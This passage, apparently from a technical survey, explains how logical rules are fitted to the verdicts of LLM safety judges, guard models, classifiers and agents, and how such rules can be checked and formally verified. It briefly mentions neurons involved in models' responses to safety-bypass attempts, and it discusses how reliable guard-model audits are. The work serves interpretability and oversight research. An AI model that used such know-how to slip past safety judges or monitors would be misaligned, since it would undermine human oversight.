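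An auditor can often tell which of these applies. If the agent took different actions in recorded states with identical predicate values, either the predicates are inadequate or the agent is acting at random, and running it again from the same state will show which. If the rules match the record but disagree with the agent in states reached by following the rules, the record is too narrow. If the rules agree with the agent almost everywhere but still score badly, the few disagreements are worth examining one by one, because a single wrong action, such as Mario failing to go right at one step, may explain the low score.

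## Rules fitted to the judgments of language models and annotators

A researcher can list useful predicates for a grid or a Mario level by looking at the squares. Annotators who label text as safe or unsafe respond to its meaning, for which there is no ready-made list of predicates. Some recent studies have a language model propose predicates about the text, while others read them from the internal states of the model under study.

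The annotator may be a person or a language model, which developers call a judge when it grades text. Both normally work from a written policy, but a language model may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled data in five languages and found that they mostly kept to their own safety boundary when told to apply a different one. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judges' verdicts on a full policy conflicted with their verdicts on single rules. If a policy calls a text unsafe when it breaks any of ten rules, such a conflict occurs when a judge calls a text unsafe under the full policy but finds no violation when checking the rules one at a time, or the reverse. A policy written as an OR of rules can therefore misdescribe a judge even if every rule in it is clear.

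### Concepts as predicates

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, infer each annotator's policy from past labels. Asking annotators for their reasons takes extra work, and the reasons that people and language models give may not be the ones that drove the decision. Their *Annotator Policy Models* are built as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses, and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety.
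2. A program removes near-duplicates and groups similar phrases, and GPT-4o names each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, compares each text with each concept. The closest matches, about ten per text, count as present.
4. The column-generation learner of Dash and colleagues fits a DNF to one annotator's labels.

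A text counts as safe unless it satisfies at least one term. The rules contain no negations because Oesterling and colleagues wanted to avoid rules such as "unsafe if it does not mention food", which could fit the data by accident. This restriction makes every rule set monotone, so none can include an exemption such as "mentions a weapon, unless the response is a refusal". A positive concept such as "the model complies" could replace the negation, but the 483 concepts are mostly topics.

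The rule set for GPT-4o on BeaverTails has 12 terms. Four of the most common are

weaponry OR explosives and explosive devices OR evasion techniques OR (substances AND drug consumption methods).

Read literally, the rule classifies a museum's description of a medieval sword as unsafe, but GPT-4o probably wouldn't. The experiment used only the part of BeaverTails about drugs, weapons and banned substances, where a mention of weapons may be a good sign of a harmful answer. The rule is a hypothesis about GPT-4o's judgments of that kind of text and could fail badly on other text, such as a history website.

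### How often the rules match

The second dataset, WildGuardMix, also contains prompts and responses, and Oesterling and colleagues reused the BeaverTails concepts for it. The table gives each rule set's fidelity on held-out texts and its true positive rate, which is the share of the annotator's "unsafe" texts that satisfy at least one term.

| Annotator | BeaverTails: fidelity | True positive rate | WildGuardMix: fidelity | True positive rate |
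|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 0.78 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.75 | 77% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 0.53 | 79% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 0.47 | 80% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 0.72 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Dataset's own labels | 91% | 0.88 | 77% | 0.62 |

The abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but only two of the ten DNF results for language models are that high. All five models were old by 2026, so rules could fit the judgments of current models better or worse.

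The true positive rate matters because a safety policy mainly describes what is unsafe. Of the BeaverTails texts that Qwen3-4B labeled unsafe, 53% match no term in the rule set. The rules do not explain those labels, and someone relying on the rules would conclude that Qwen3-4B had labeled the texts safe.

Fidelity can be high despite this failure when most texts are safe. For Qwen2-7B on WildGuardMix, the rules miss 52% of the unsafe texts but are wrong on only 21% of all texts. Unsafe texts therefore make up at most 40% of the total (0.21 / 0.52), so the empty rule "always safe" would agree with Qwen2-7B at least 60% of the time.

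On BeaverTails, any two of the language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of texts, while the rule sets disagreed with the models they were fitted to on 17% to 29%. For Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-4B, each model's judgments are therefore better predicted by another model's labels than by its own rule set.

*Guard models*, which screen prompts and responses for harm, are also judges. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, summarised the behaviour of two guard models, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. For each text, one language model proposes reasons for and against a verdict, and a second keeps only the reasons supported by words that influenced the guard model, according to a standard word-importance method. For example, a guard model wrongly labelled a question about how to cut the heads off some fish "harmful", and the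 explanation gives cutting off heads as the reason, "despite" the culinary context. A program then merges similar reasons across many texts into rules of the form "harmful IF u DESPITE v1, v2, …".

Such a rule fires when u and at least one of the conflicting concepts are present, so it is a small DNF: (u AND v1) OR (u AND v2) OR .... A rule for "weapon request DESPITE video game context" therefore fires on a request to build a weapon in a game but not on the same request without the game, even though the request without the game is presumably worse.

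Fidelity varied widely. On HarmBench, it was 98% for Granite Guardian and 97% for Llama Guard, but HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, so a rule that labels every request harmful would also match a guard model that flags nearly all of them. On BeaverTails, which mixes safe and unsafe texts, fidelity was 71% and 73%, the same as for a baseline that built a decision tree from individual words. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it was 74% and 60%.

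### Planted policies and edited texts

Nobody knows the correct rule set for a real annotator, so Oesterling and colleagues created two annotators with known policies by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe ("Alice") or drugs as safe ("Bob"). They fitted a model to each set of labels and compared the concepts the two models used. The concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons. The method can therefore recover a difference that is large and matches the available concepts. Two annotators who disagree about whether a fictional setting excuses a request would be a harder test.

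A second test uses edited texts:

1. Take a text that the annotator called unsafe.
2. Find the concepts that led the fitted model to call it unsafe.
3. Ask GPT-4o to remove or alter those concepts with as few changes as possible.
4. Check whether the annotator and the fitted model agree about the new text.

They agreed on most edited texts, and Oesterling and colleagues report this agreement as a measure of faithfulness. It is a stricter test than agreement on ordinary held-out texts, because the edits target the concepts that the model relies on. DNFs did better for the GPT annotators and weighted scorecards for the Qwen annotators.

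Editing out a rule's concepts still can't show that they caused the original verdict. One edit turned advice on secretly shipping a bomb into advice on shipping a gift. Any sensible annotator would change its verdict after that edit, whichever concepts the rule contained. A control in which GPT-4o edited out randomly chosen concepts would show how much the rules contribute, but the study doesn't include one.

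Another edit left instructions for a petrol bomb intact and added a note calling them fictional. The annotator, also GPT-4o, changed its verdict to safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat such edits as a failure of the editor. They also suggest that, for this annotator, a disclaimer can excuse dangerous content. A DNF without negations can't state such an exemption, so an auditor should collect these cases.

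### Comparing two annotators' rules

Because every annotator's model draws on the same concepts, a program can compare two rule sets by listing the terms that appear in one but not the other. The rule sets printed for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B on BeaverTails show how this can mislead. They share four terms, which leaves eight unique to GPT-4o and five unique to Qwen3-4B. Two of the apparent differences are

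- GPT-4o: substances AND drug consumption methods
- Qwen3-4B: drug consumption methods

Every text that satisfies the first term also satisfies the second. The comparison lists both terms as unique, although the annotators agree on every text that satisfies the first term.

"Weaponry" is a more serious case. It is a term on its own in GPT-4o's DNF and is absent from Qwen3-4B's, but Qwen3-4B probably objects to weapons too. Oesterling and colleagues also fitted a weighted scorecard to Qwen3-4B's labels, and "weaponry" has the second-largest weight in it. Qwen3-4B's DNF misses more than half of the model's unsafe verdicts, probably including those about weapons. When a rule set has a low true positive rate, a missing term is weak evidence about what the annotator accepts. Some terms that appear in only one annotator's DNF may also be accidents of the search.

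For a safer comparison, an auditor can find the texts on which only one of the two rule sets fires, then check how each annotator labelled them.

### What the rules showed about human raters

Oesterling and colleagues applied this comparison to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The raters had to judge only the chatbot's responses, many of which answered provocative users. The list for this dataset has 54 concepts, including ones for how each side behaves, such as "model: changing the subject". A small language model decided which concepts each conversation contained. Comparing each rater's DNF with one fitted to expert labels turned up three patterns:

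- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, even when the chatbot responded safely.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- Others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics.

Oesterling and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a misreading of the instructions and the other two as gaps in the policy, which doesn't settle whether a deflection or a follow-up question is acceptable. The distinction is useful because each problem has a different remedy. But the researchers acknowledge that their models show where annotators disagree and not why. A rater who penalises the user's behaviour may have misunderstood the task, or may think that a chatbot should end such a conversation. Once the rules have identified these raters, asking a few of them for their reasons would take little effort.

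They then fitted a DNF to the majority verdict within each demographic group. The DNF for millennials had an extra term compared with the one for older raters. This term had three conditions: a false claim presented as true, a kind and empathetic model, and a change of subject. It matched a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly, then asked about Mount Everest. The DNF for college-educated raters had an extra term with four conditions compared with the one for raters who had at most finished high school. That term matched a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough.

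The 54 concepts can form about 343,000 terms of one to four concepts, but there are only 350 conversations to test them on. A term that combines several concepts can easily fit one unusual conversation by chance. Oesterling and colleagues refitted their weighted scorecards on 1,000 random subsamples and found most weights stable, with some exceptions for racial groups. That check doesn't cover the DNF terms.

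To test whether the unique terms reflect real differences, they took the conversations that group A called unsafe and group B called safe, and measured the share on which a term unique to A fires and no shared term does. This measure doesn't penalise false alarms. If A's only unique term fired on every conversation and there were no shared terms, the measure would be 1. It should be reported with how often A's unique terms fire on conversations that both groups called safe.

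Oesterling and colleagues do not claim a causal link between demographic identity and safety values, and they warn against using the group rules to predict an individual's views. They present the rules as a way to find disagreements worth a closer look. They also suggest adding the unique terms of under-represented groups to the majority's rule set. Since an extra term can only add unsafe verdicts, this would preserve objections that are lost in a majority vote. It would also preserve terms that fit a group's judgments only by chance, so someone should check each term before adding it.

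### Reading variables from inside a classifier

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, take their predicates from the model itself. Their main source models are versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, each trained further for one task, such as detecting spam or toxic comments. As a classifier reads a text, every layer produces a list of numbers for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. J-Miner turns these internal states into yes-or-no variables:

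1. For each of the last ten layers and each token of the text, it estimates how the internal state would affect the final layer. It then uses the classifier's own output step to score every token in the vocabulary.
2. It keeps the three highest-scoring tokens and discards the names of the task and its labels.
3. A variable such as "worse" is true for a text if "worse" is among the top three at any of these layers and positions.
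4. It ranks the variables by how much more often they are true for one of the classifier's verdicts than for the other, and keeps the top 16.

It then fits two kinds of rule to the classifier's predictions. One is a *scorecard*, which adds up weights for the 16 variables and compares the total with zero. The other is a Boolean tree with at most five literals, each using a different variable. The table shows fidelity on held-out texts. The last column is for a scorecard whose 16 variables indicate whether particular words appear in the text.

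| Task | Boolean tree | 16-variable scorecard | 16-word scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Mean | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

The 88.8% in the abstract is for the scorecards. The trees average 2.8 points lower but use at most five variables, which makes them a good choice if someone has to read the rule.

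The search allows ANDs and ORs to alternate, so it can return trees that aren't in DNF, such as (a OR b) AND (c OR d OR e). Multiplying this out gives six terms of two literals each, and no tree of this size needs more than six terms. Each tree therefore has a short equivalent DNF, but the fidelity figures don't come from a search over DNFs.

### Why "worse" need not mean "worse"

On the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "worse" and "amazing" are both true, though neither word is in the text. "Amazing" comes from the token positions of "soooo", so it may reflect emphasis rather than praise. The Boolean rule returns "negative" because a positive result requires "bad" and "worse" to be false. The scorecard also returns "negative" because its negative weights outweigh the positive weight for "amazing".

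This is typical of the six tasks, where the named word appeared in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where its variable was true. When Gao and colleagues ignored the cases where the word appeared and refitted the scorecards, mean fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.6%. Using only those cases reduced it to 63.3%. NOT "worse" is just as easy to misread. It means that "worse" never reached the top three, not that anything is better.

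The names also depend on how the researcher reads the internal states. On four tasks, Gao and colleagues skipped the estimate of how each state affects the final layer and scored the vocabulary directly. Mean fidelity rose from 89.9% to 90.8%, but only 24 of the 64 selected variables had complete English words as names, compared with 63 when the estimate was used. The rest were word fragments or tokens in other scripts. Unnamed variables found by a separately trained network reached 91.7%. A clear name therefore doesn't make a variable better at predicting the classifier's verdicts, and someone still has to check what makes the variable true.

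To test the connection to the text, Gao and colleagues found the true variable that contributed most to the scorecard for each text, deleted the words at the positions where it appeared, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction. It did in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. Unlike the edited-text test for annotators, this test has a control, so the difference is good evidence that the rules help locate influential words. But the prediction still failed in about two cases in five, and deleting a word can change several variables at once.

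### A better match with worse reasons

Gao and colleagues also trained a much smaller network to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the scorecards could run without the classifier. This network got an average of 3.7 of the 16 variables wrong per text, yet the scorecards' mean fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. A version also trained to match the classifier's verdicts got more variables wrong, an average of 4.2, but fidelity rose to 93.3%.

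This is possible because some errors push the score towards the classifier's verdict. Suppose the classifier labels a tweet negative, but its own variables give a slightly positive total. If the small network wrongly marks "dead" as true, the total may become negative and match the verdict. For sarcasm, the second version raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3% while predicting the variables worse than the first. Those scorecards imitate the classifier well, but the variables they cite are often false according to the classifier's internal states.

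Gao and colleagues also refitted the scorecards, keeping the same 16 variables for each task but fitting the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' predictions. The refitted scorecards still matched the classifiers 88.7% of the time. On the 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the original scorecards repeated 66% of the mistakes and the refitted ones 64%. The original weights therefore contain little information specific to those classifiers, and most of the scorecards' connection to the classifiers comes from the variables.

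### Rules about single neurons

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) directly change the internal states of the model being explained, which they call the source model. In their arithmetic experiments, a language model proposes predicates such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result between 175 and 200". A rule learner uses these to separate the sums that the source model gets right from those it gets wrong. The method then looks for influential neurons by replacing neurons' values with a baseline, such as their average, and checking which answers change. For each influential neuron, it fits a rule that predicts which inputs the replacement affects.

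Unlike the other rules in this section, these describe when a part of the model matters. A rule might state that a particular neuron matters when the result of a sum is between 175 and 200, without predicting the model's answer. Anyone with access to the weights can test the rule by disabling the neuron on new sums with results inside and outside that range.

Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 neurons that influenced how three language models of up to 7 billion parameters did arithmetic or responded to attempts to bypass their safety training. For 399 of these neurons (23%), a rule predicted when the neuron would affect behaviour, with a correlation of at least 0.7 on held-out inputs. No rule met that standard for the other 77%, although they also affected behaviour. Disabling all the influential neurons together changed at least 97.6% of the correct answers and successful bypasses. This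 result is less surprising given that the method selected neurons whose removal changes outcomes.

### What the two kinds of predicate establish

A rule about texts can describe the judgments of any annotator, including a person, and anyone can look for a counterexample by writing a new text. If the rules list "weaponry" as unsafe, a tester can submit a description of a medieval sword to see whether the annotator judges it unsafe. Such a rule is evidence about which texts receive which verdicts, but not about how the annotator reaches them. A correct rule can also look wrong if the embedding model fails to detect a weapon in a text.

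A rule over internal states is evidence that a simple formula can recover most of the source model's verdicts from information inside the model, but it doesn't show that the model uses that formula. J-Miner takes only its variables from the model's internal states. It fits its trees and scorecards to the classifier's verdicts, just as Oesterling and colleagues fit theirs to an annotator's labels. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) also aims to combine the two approaches. According to Gao and colleagues, it builds rules from neurons that are above or below a threshold and uses keywords to connect them to the text.

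The rule also doesn't show how the classifier computes the variables. The classifier has to identify "soooo bad" as strong criticism before "worse" can be true, and the rule describes only the easy step after that, from criticism to a negative verdict.

The fidelity figures therefore wouldn't show which approach is better even if the tasks and source models were the same. Gao and colleagues compared internal variables with predicates about the text for the same classifiers, and the internal variables scored 17 points higher on average. But their text predicates only recorded whether single words were present. A fairer comparison would fit rules to the same classifier's predictions using concepts such as "the reviewer is disappointed", labelled by a language model.

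## What can be proved about an extracted rule set

Testing a rule set on samples shows how often it matches an annotator or an agent. Because a DNF is a logical formula, an auditor can also prove some of its properties for every possible input. Some of these proofs take a single pass through the terms, while others can take exponential time.

### Quick questions and hard ones

Darwiche and Marquis's *knowledge compilation map* compares more than a dozen ways of writing a logical formula by their length and by which questions a program can answer quickly. The table shows part of the map. "Quick" means that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula and, for listing inputs, with the number of inputs listed. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. An *ordered decision diagram* is a flowchart that tests predicates one at a time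 in a fixed order and whose branches can merge.

| Question | DNF | CNF | All prime implicants | Ordered decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it ever true? | quick | hard | quick | quick |
| Which inputs make it true? | quick | hard | quick | quick |
| Does a yes guarantee a given condition? | quick | hard | quick | quick |
| Is it always true? | hard | quick | quick | quick |
| Does a given condition guarantee a yes? | hard | quick | quick | quick |
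| Are two formulas equivalent? | hard | hard | quick | quick |
| How many inputs make it true? | hard | hard | hard | quick |

A DNF is true for some input if at least one of its terms is free of contradictions. It is true for every input only if its terms together cover all inputs, which depends on how they overlap.

Listing every prime implicant makes most of the hard questions quick to answer. An always-true function has only one prime implicant, the empty term, and two functions are equivalent exactly when they have the same prime implicants. But a short DNF can have exponentially many prime implicants, and its decision diagram can also be exponentially larger than the DNF.

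Even a hard question about a small rule set may take very little time to answer, because a program can try every combination of the predicates' truth values.

### Checking a safety requirement in both directions

In the grid example, L means lava is ahead, S means the left square is safe, and G means the goal is on the left. The agent turns left when (L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G), turns right when L AND NOT S, and goes forward when NOT L AND NOT G.

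To prove that the agent never goes forward into lava, an auditor can check that every term of the forward rule contains NOT L. The rule's only term, NOT L AND NOT G, does. If the term were shortened to NOT G, the check would fail, and the term would give a counterexample in which there is lava ahead and no goal on the left. A program can check a longer rule term by term, in time proportional to the rule's length.

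Now suppose that the auditor wants to prove that the agent always turns when lava is ahead. The rule for turning either way is

(L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G) OR (L AND NOT S).

Setting L to true reduces the rule to S OR NOT S, which is always true, so the rule passes. No single term is enough to show this, because each covers only some of the lava states. In general this check is *coNP-complete*. One lava state in which no term is true refutes the requirement, and such a state is easy to verify, but no known polynomial-time method always finds one or proves that none exists. The check is this hard because the turn rule could be any DNF that doesn't mention L. Such a rule passes exactly when it is always true, and deciding whether a DNF is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

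Some cases are easier because they need no search. A term with k literals left after L is set to true covers 1/2^k of the lava states. If these shares add up to less than 1, the terms miss at least one lava state. For example, seven terms that each have three literals left together cover at most seven eighths of the lava states, so the rule fails.

If no two terms can be true together, the shares of states they cover add up exactly, and a total of 1 proves that the terms cover every state. A program can check for overlaps quickly, because two terms exclude each other when one contains a literal and the other its negation. The four terms of the grid policy all exclude one another and each covers a quarter of the states, which proves that exactly one action applies in every state. "Always turn when lava is ahead" then follows from "never go forward into lava", so it is enough to check the second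 rule, which is easier.

If the policy has no forward rule and goes forward by default when no turn rule fires, there are no forward terms to inspect. Proving that it never goes forward into lava then requires proving that the turn rules cover every state with lava ahead.

Decision trees are much easier to analyze than DNFs because their paths never overlap. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, considered nine questions about a classifier, such as how many inputs a class contains, whether a feature ever matters, and which features all members of a class share. All nine have fast algorithms for decision trees but are NP-hard for DNFs, partly because each algorithm is required to handle both classes. For example, checking whether all inputs in the yes class share a condition is quick for a DNF, since it is the same check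 as "never go forward into lava", and only the no class makes the question hard.

For the hard direction, an auditor would normally use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a CNF true. Negating the turn rule gives a CNF of the same length, and the growth described earlier occurs only when someone multiplies it out into a DNF. Adding L gives

L AND (NOT L OR NOT S) AND (L OR NOT G) AND (NOT L OR S).

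When L is true, the first bracket requires the left square to be unsafe and the last requires it to be safe. No state satisfies both, which proves the requirement. If the requirement were false, the solver would have returned a lava state in which the agent does not turn. The solver can also test whether two rule sets are equivalent by searching for an input on which only one of them is true. Someone who has many questions about the same rule, or who wants to count the inputs that satisfy it, may do better to convert the rule into a decision diagram once and query that.

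### When predicates depend on one another

These checks treat every combination of predicate values as possible. Suppose the forward rule is C AND NOT G, where C means that the path ahead is clear. The check fails because the term doesn't contain NOT L, but the counterexample has both lava and a clear path ahead, which can't happen. Adding the constraint NOT (L AND C) removes this false alarm.

A program now has to check whether each term is consistent with L and the constraints. This remains quick if every constraint involves at most two predicates, but arbitrary constraints can make it NP-hard. It is better to give the constraints to a solver as they are than to multiply them into the DNF. Darwiche and Marquis show that combining two DNFs with AND is quick, but combining many can produce an exponentially long result. For example, twenty constraints of the form "not both", each on a different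 pair of predicates, multiply out to more than a million terms.

Constraints on the environment can also make a rule pass a check it would otherwise fail. Let L mean that lava is ahead, S that the left square is safe, and R that the right square is safe. Suppose the agent turns when (L AND S) OR (L AND R) is true. It does not turn if lava is ahead and both side squares are unsafe. If the grid has no such dead ends, S OR R holds whenever lava is ahead, so the agent always turns when it faces lava. The proof no longer applies if the agent moves to a grid with a dead end.

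A false constraint on the possible states can exclude a real state that violates the property being checked. If the constraints contradict one another, they exclude every state, so every check passes. An auditor should confirm that at least one state satisfies the constraints and that no recorded state breaks them.

Thresholds on the same number always depend on one another. Ten different age thresholds have 1,024 combinations of yes and no answers, but only 11 can occur. Counting the 1,013 impossible combinations would give a misleading estimate of how much of the population a term covers.

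### Minimal reasons for a single decision

When a DNF returns yes, the term that fired is a sufficient reason, but it may include unnecessary conditions. For example, when lava is ahead (L) and the left square is safe (S), the term L AND S fires in the rule for turning left or right, although L alone is enough. Showing that L is enough requires proving that the agent always turns when lava is ahead. Deriving even one minimal reason for a yes can therefore be hard, which is one of the nine results Audemard and colleagues prove.

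A minimal reason is easier to find for a "no" than for a "yes", although a "no" usually takes more literals to explain. The reason must include a false literal from every term. A program can start with all the false literals and drop them one at a time, as long as at least one remains from every term. The result is minimal because no remaining literal can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest possible reason. Suppose a rule admits anyone who has an ID and at least one of five other documents, written as five terms. For someone who has none of the six, "no ID" is a complete reason. A program that dropped "no ID" first would end up listing the other five missing documents, which is also a minimal reason.

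Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability via Short Formulas*, proved that deciding whether a DNF's negative answer has an explanation of a given size is NP-complete. For arbitrary formulas, with positive or negative answers, the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which researchers believe is harder. The extra difficulty arises because a program has to search through candidate explanations and may have to solve a coNP problem to check each one. They point out that many applications need explanations for only one answer, such as rejected insurance applications. If the DNF lists the grounds for approval, explaining a rejection is the easier, NP-complete problem.

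The program, written in answer set programming, explained why arrangements of queens on a chessboard did or did not solve a puzzle. Its running time grew exponentially with the size of the puzzle, and it took longer to explain failures than successes. The longer times for failures fit the theory, because such puzzles are ANDs of constraints, so the answers that are easy and hard to explain are the reverse of those for DNF rules.

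### From the rules to the source model

A property proved about the rules also holds for the source model if the rules and the model agree on every relevant input. For the property "never go forward into lava", the relevant inputs are the states with lava ahead. The predicates must also be correct. If the program that computes "lava ahead" fails to detect dark lava, the agent can step into it without violating the property as proved.

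Baugh and colleagues, for example, translated the thresholded network exactly into rules, but thresholding had already changed some of the trained network's decisions.

An exact representation may describe something other than the classifier or policy it is meant to explain. In *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to control the traffic lights at a crossing. The network received the state of eight streams of traffic, each divided into up to ten cells that were either occupied or empty. They recorded its decisions in 100 simulated runs, wrote each recorded state and action as a term in a DNF, and converted the DNF into a form that supports fast counting.

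In one query, a vehicle was in the nearest cell of the lanes going straight from the east, the left-turn cell from the east was unknown, and every other cell was empty. The tool gave each of the two east–west light phases a 50% likelihood. These likelihoods come from counting the recorded possibilities for the unknown cell. They don't mean that the controller chooses at random, because the method assumes that it always takes the same action in the same state.

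The answers are exact for the record but not for the network. A controller that sees seven cells in each stream has 2^56 possible states, and 100 runs can reach only a tiny fraction of them. If an action has a likelihood of 0%, the record has no example of it, but the controller might still take it.

Without an exact translation, the guarantee has to be statistical. If the rule set and the model agree on m random inputs, their disagreement rate is below roughly 3/m at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as in the earlier check with 59 inputs. This limit is 1% for 300 inputs and 0.1% for 3,000.

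This limit applies to the whole population of states and can be much weaker for the dangerous ones. If lava is ahead in one state in a hundred, 3,000 random states include about 30 with lava, and the limit for those rises to about 10%. An auditor who cares about lava should sample lava states directly.

Long runs need much lower disagreement rates. If steps are independent and each has a 99% chance of agreement, the chance of agreement on all steps of a 100-step run is 37%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a disagreement rate of about 0.05% per step, and supporting that rate takes about 5,800 samples with no disagreements.

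If disagreements are not independent, a cruder bound adds up the risk at each step. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies this bound to drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid. Farooq and Iqbal fitted a decision tree to each drone's network, with 97.9% fidelity for a team of five. Then they translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in systems with random steps. PRISM calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision within 200 steps, below their limit of 1%.

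The bound for the original networks is 0.3% plus 200 times the disagreement rate of 2.1%, or more than 420%. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is useless. It would be below 1% only if the disagreement rate were under 0.0035%, or about one decision in 29,000.

They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. The figures for capturing all three targets matched less closely, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain why the collision figures agree. The simulation is better evidence about the networks than the PRISM result, since it runs them directly. The PRISM model isn't exact even for the trees, because it replaces some drones with statistical approximations and sometimes picks an action at random.

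The five-drone model had 1.28 million states and took 52 minutes to check, and the seven-drone model had 9.87 million and took almost four hours. Each tree had about 1,800 leaves, too many for a person to read. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes on the paths to collision-prone leaves.

### Networks with an exact logical form

If a network's inputs are all yes or no and each of its units outputs only 0 or 1, the network is a logical formula. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, convert each unit into a small circuit, connect the circuits, and convert the result into a *sentential decision diagram*, which generalises the ordered binary decision diagram. The diagram matches the final network on every input, but not necessarily the network as trained, because they replaced its smooth units with on-off ones after training.

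One network distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, with 98.74% accuracy. Its diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. For one image of a zero, the shortest explanation was three white pixels. If those three are white, the network returns "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues used this to build an image that looks like a one but contains those three white pixels, and the network classified it as a zero. The explanation is correct about the network, even though three white pixels would be a terrible reason for a person to call an image a zero.

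Exact counting also showed that two networks with similar accuracy differed in robustness. The networks were trained to tell ones from twos and were 98.2% and 96.9% accurate. Averaged over all 2^256 possible images, it takes 11.8 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.6 to change the second's. Most of those images look like noise, so the smaller gap on the test images, where the averages were 4.5 and 2.6, is more relevant.

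Converting even one unit can require too much memory. A single unit with 256 inputs reached 98.6% accuracy on zeros and ones when its weights were rounded to two digits. With five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also uses decision diagrams to count inputs, for networks with one-bit weights. A more recent approach builds the network from logic gates. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) translates such a network directly into clauses for a SAT solver, which can check robustness and fairness over the whole input space.

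Truth-table networks stay closer to readable rules. A program can write out the full truth table of each block, whatever weights the block has learned. According to *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023), the extracted rules produce the same outputs as the network, even after they are shortened with "don't care" entries like those in circuit design. A later step reduces the number of rules and can lower accuracy, so the equivalence holds only before that step. A companion paper, *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023), converts the formulas into decision diagrams to make them easier to read.

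### Proofs about many steps

"Never go forward into lava" concerns one decision at a time, but whether a cart can keep a pole balanced depends on a long series of decisions and on the physics of the cart. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which repeatedly fits a decision tree to a trained policy's choices, adding new data as it goes. The paper proved that a tree for the cart-and-pole task was correct for the first ten steps. The proof is about the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree in place of the original policy.

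König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, extend such proofs to many more steps. They train the trees directly, so there is no source network to match. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a term made of numerical thresholds, such as "angle below 0.1 and speed above 0.3", and the method works as follows:

1. Represent all possible starting states as a box, with a range for each quantity.
2. Cut the box wherever it crosses a threshold in the tree, so that each piece lies within one leaf and has one action.
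3. Calculate a new box that contains every state each piece could reach in one step.
4. Check whether any new box extends into an unsafe region, and repeat from step 2.

Because the new boxes can be slightly too large, an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm, but a "safe" result is a proof. When a check fails, VESPA traces the bad boxes back a few steps, trains the tree further from those states and checks it again.

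Before any further training, König and colleagues checked three VIPER trees and three directly trained ones, all with nearly perfect scores. None passed the check for the full 200 steps. One VIPER tree failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly find no failures in that tree, and it would take about 25 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A proof covering only ten steps would also miss the problem, since all six trees passed at that length.

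Further training raised the average number of steps proved on the cart-and-pole task from 64 to at least 93, but no tree passed for all 200. The checker ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, so the true figures may be higher. Further training also lowered the trees' average score on the ordinary task from 496 to 423 out of 500.

On a second task, driving a car out of a valley, "safe" means that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. VESPA produced a full proof in 53 of 60 runs. The same loop without the failed states produced one in 46 runs, so continuing to train and check accounted for much of the success.

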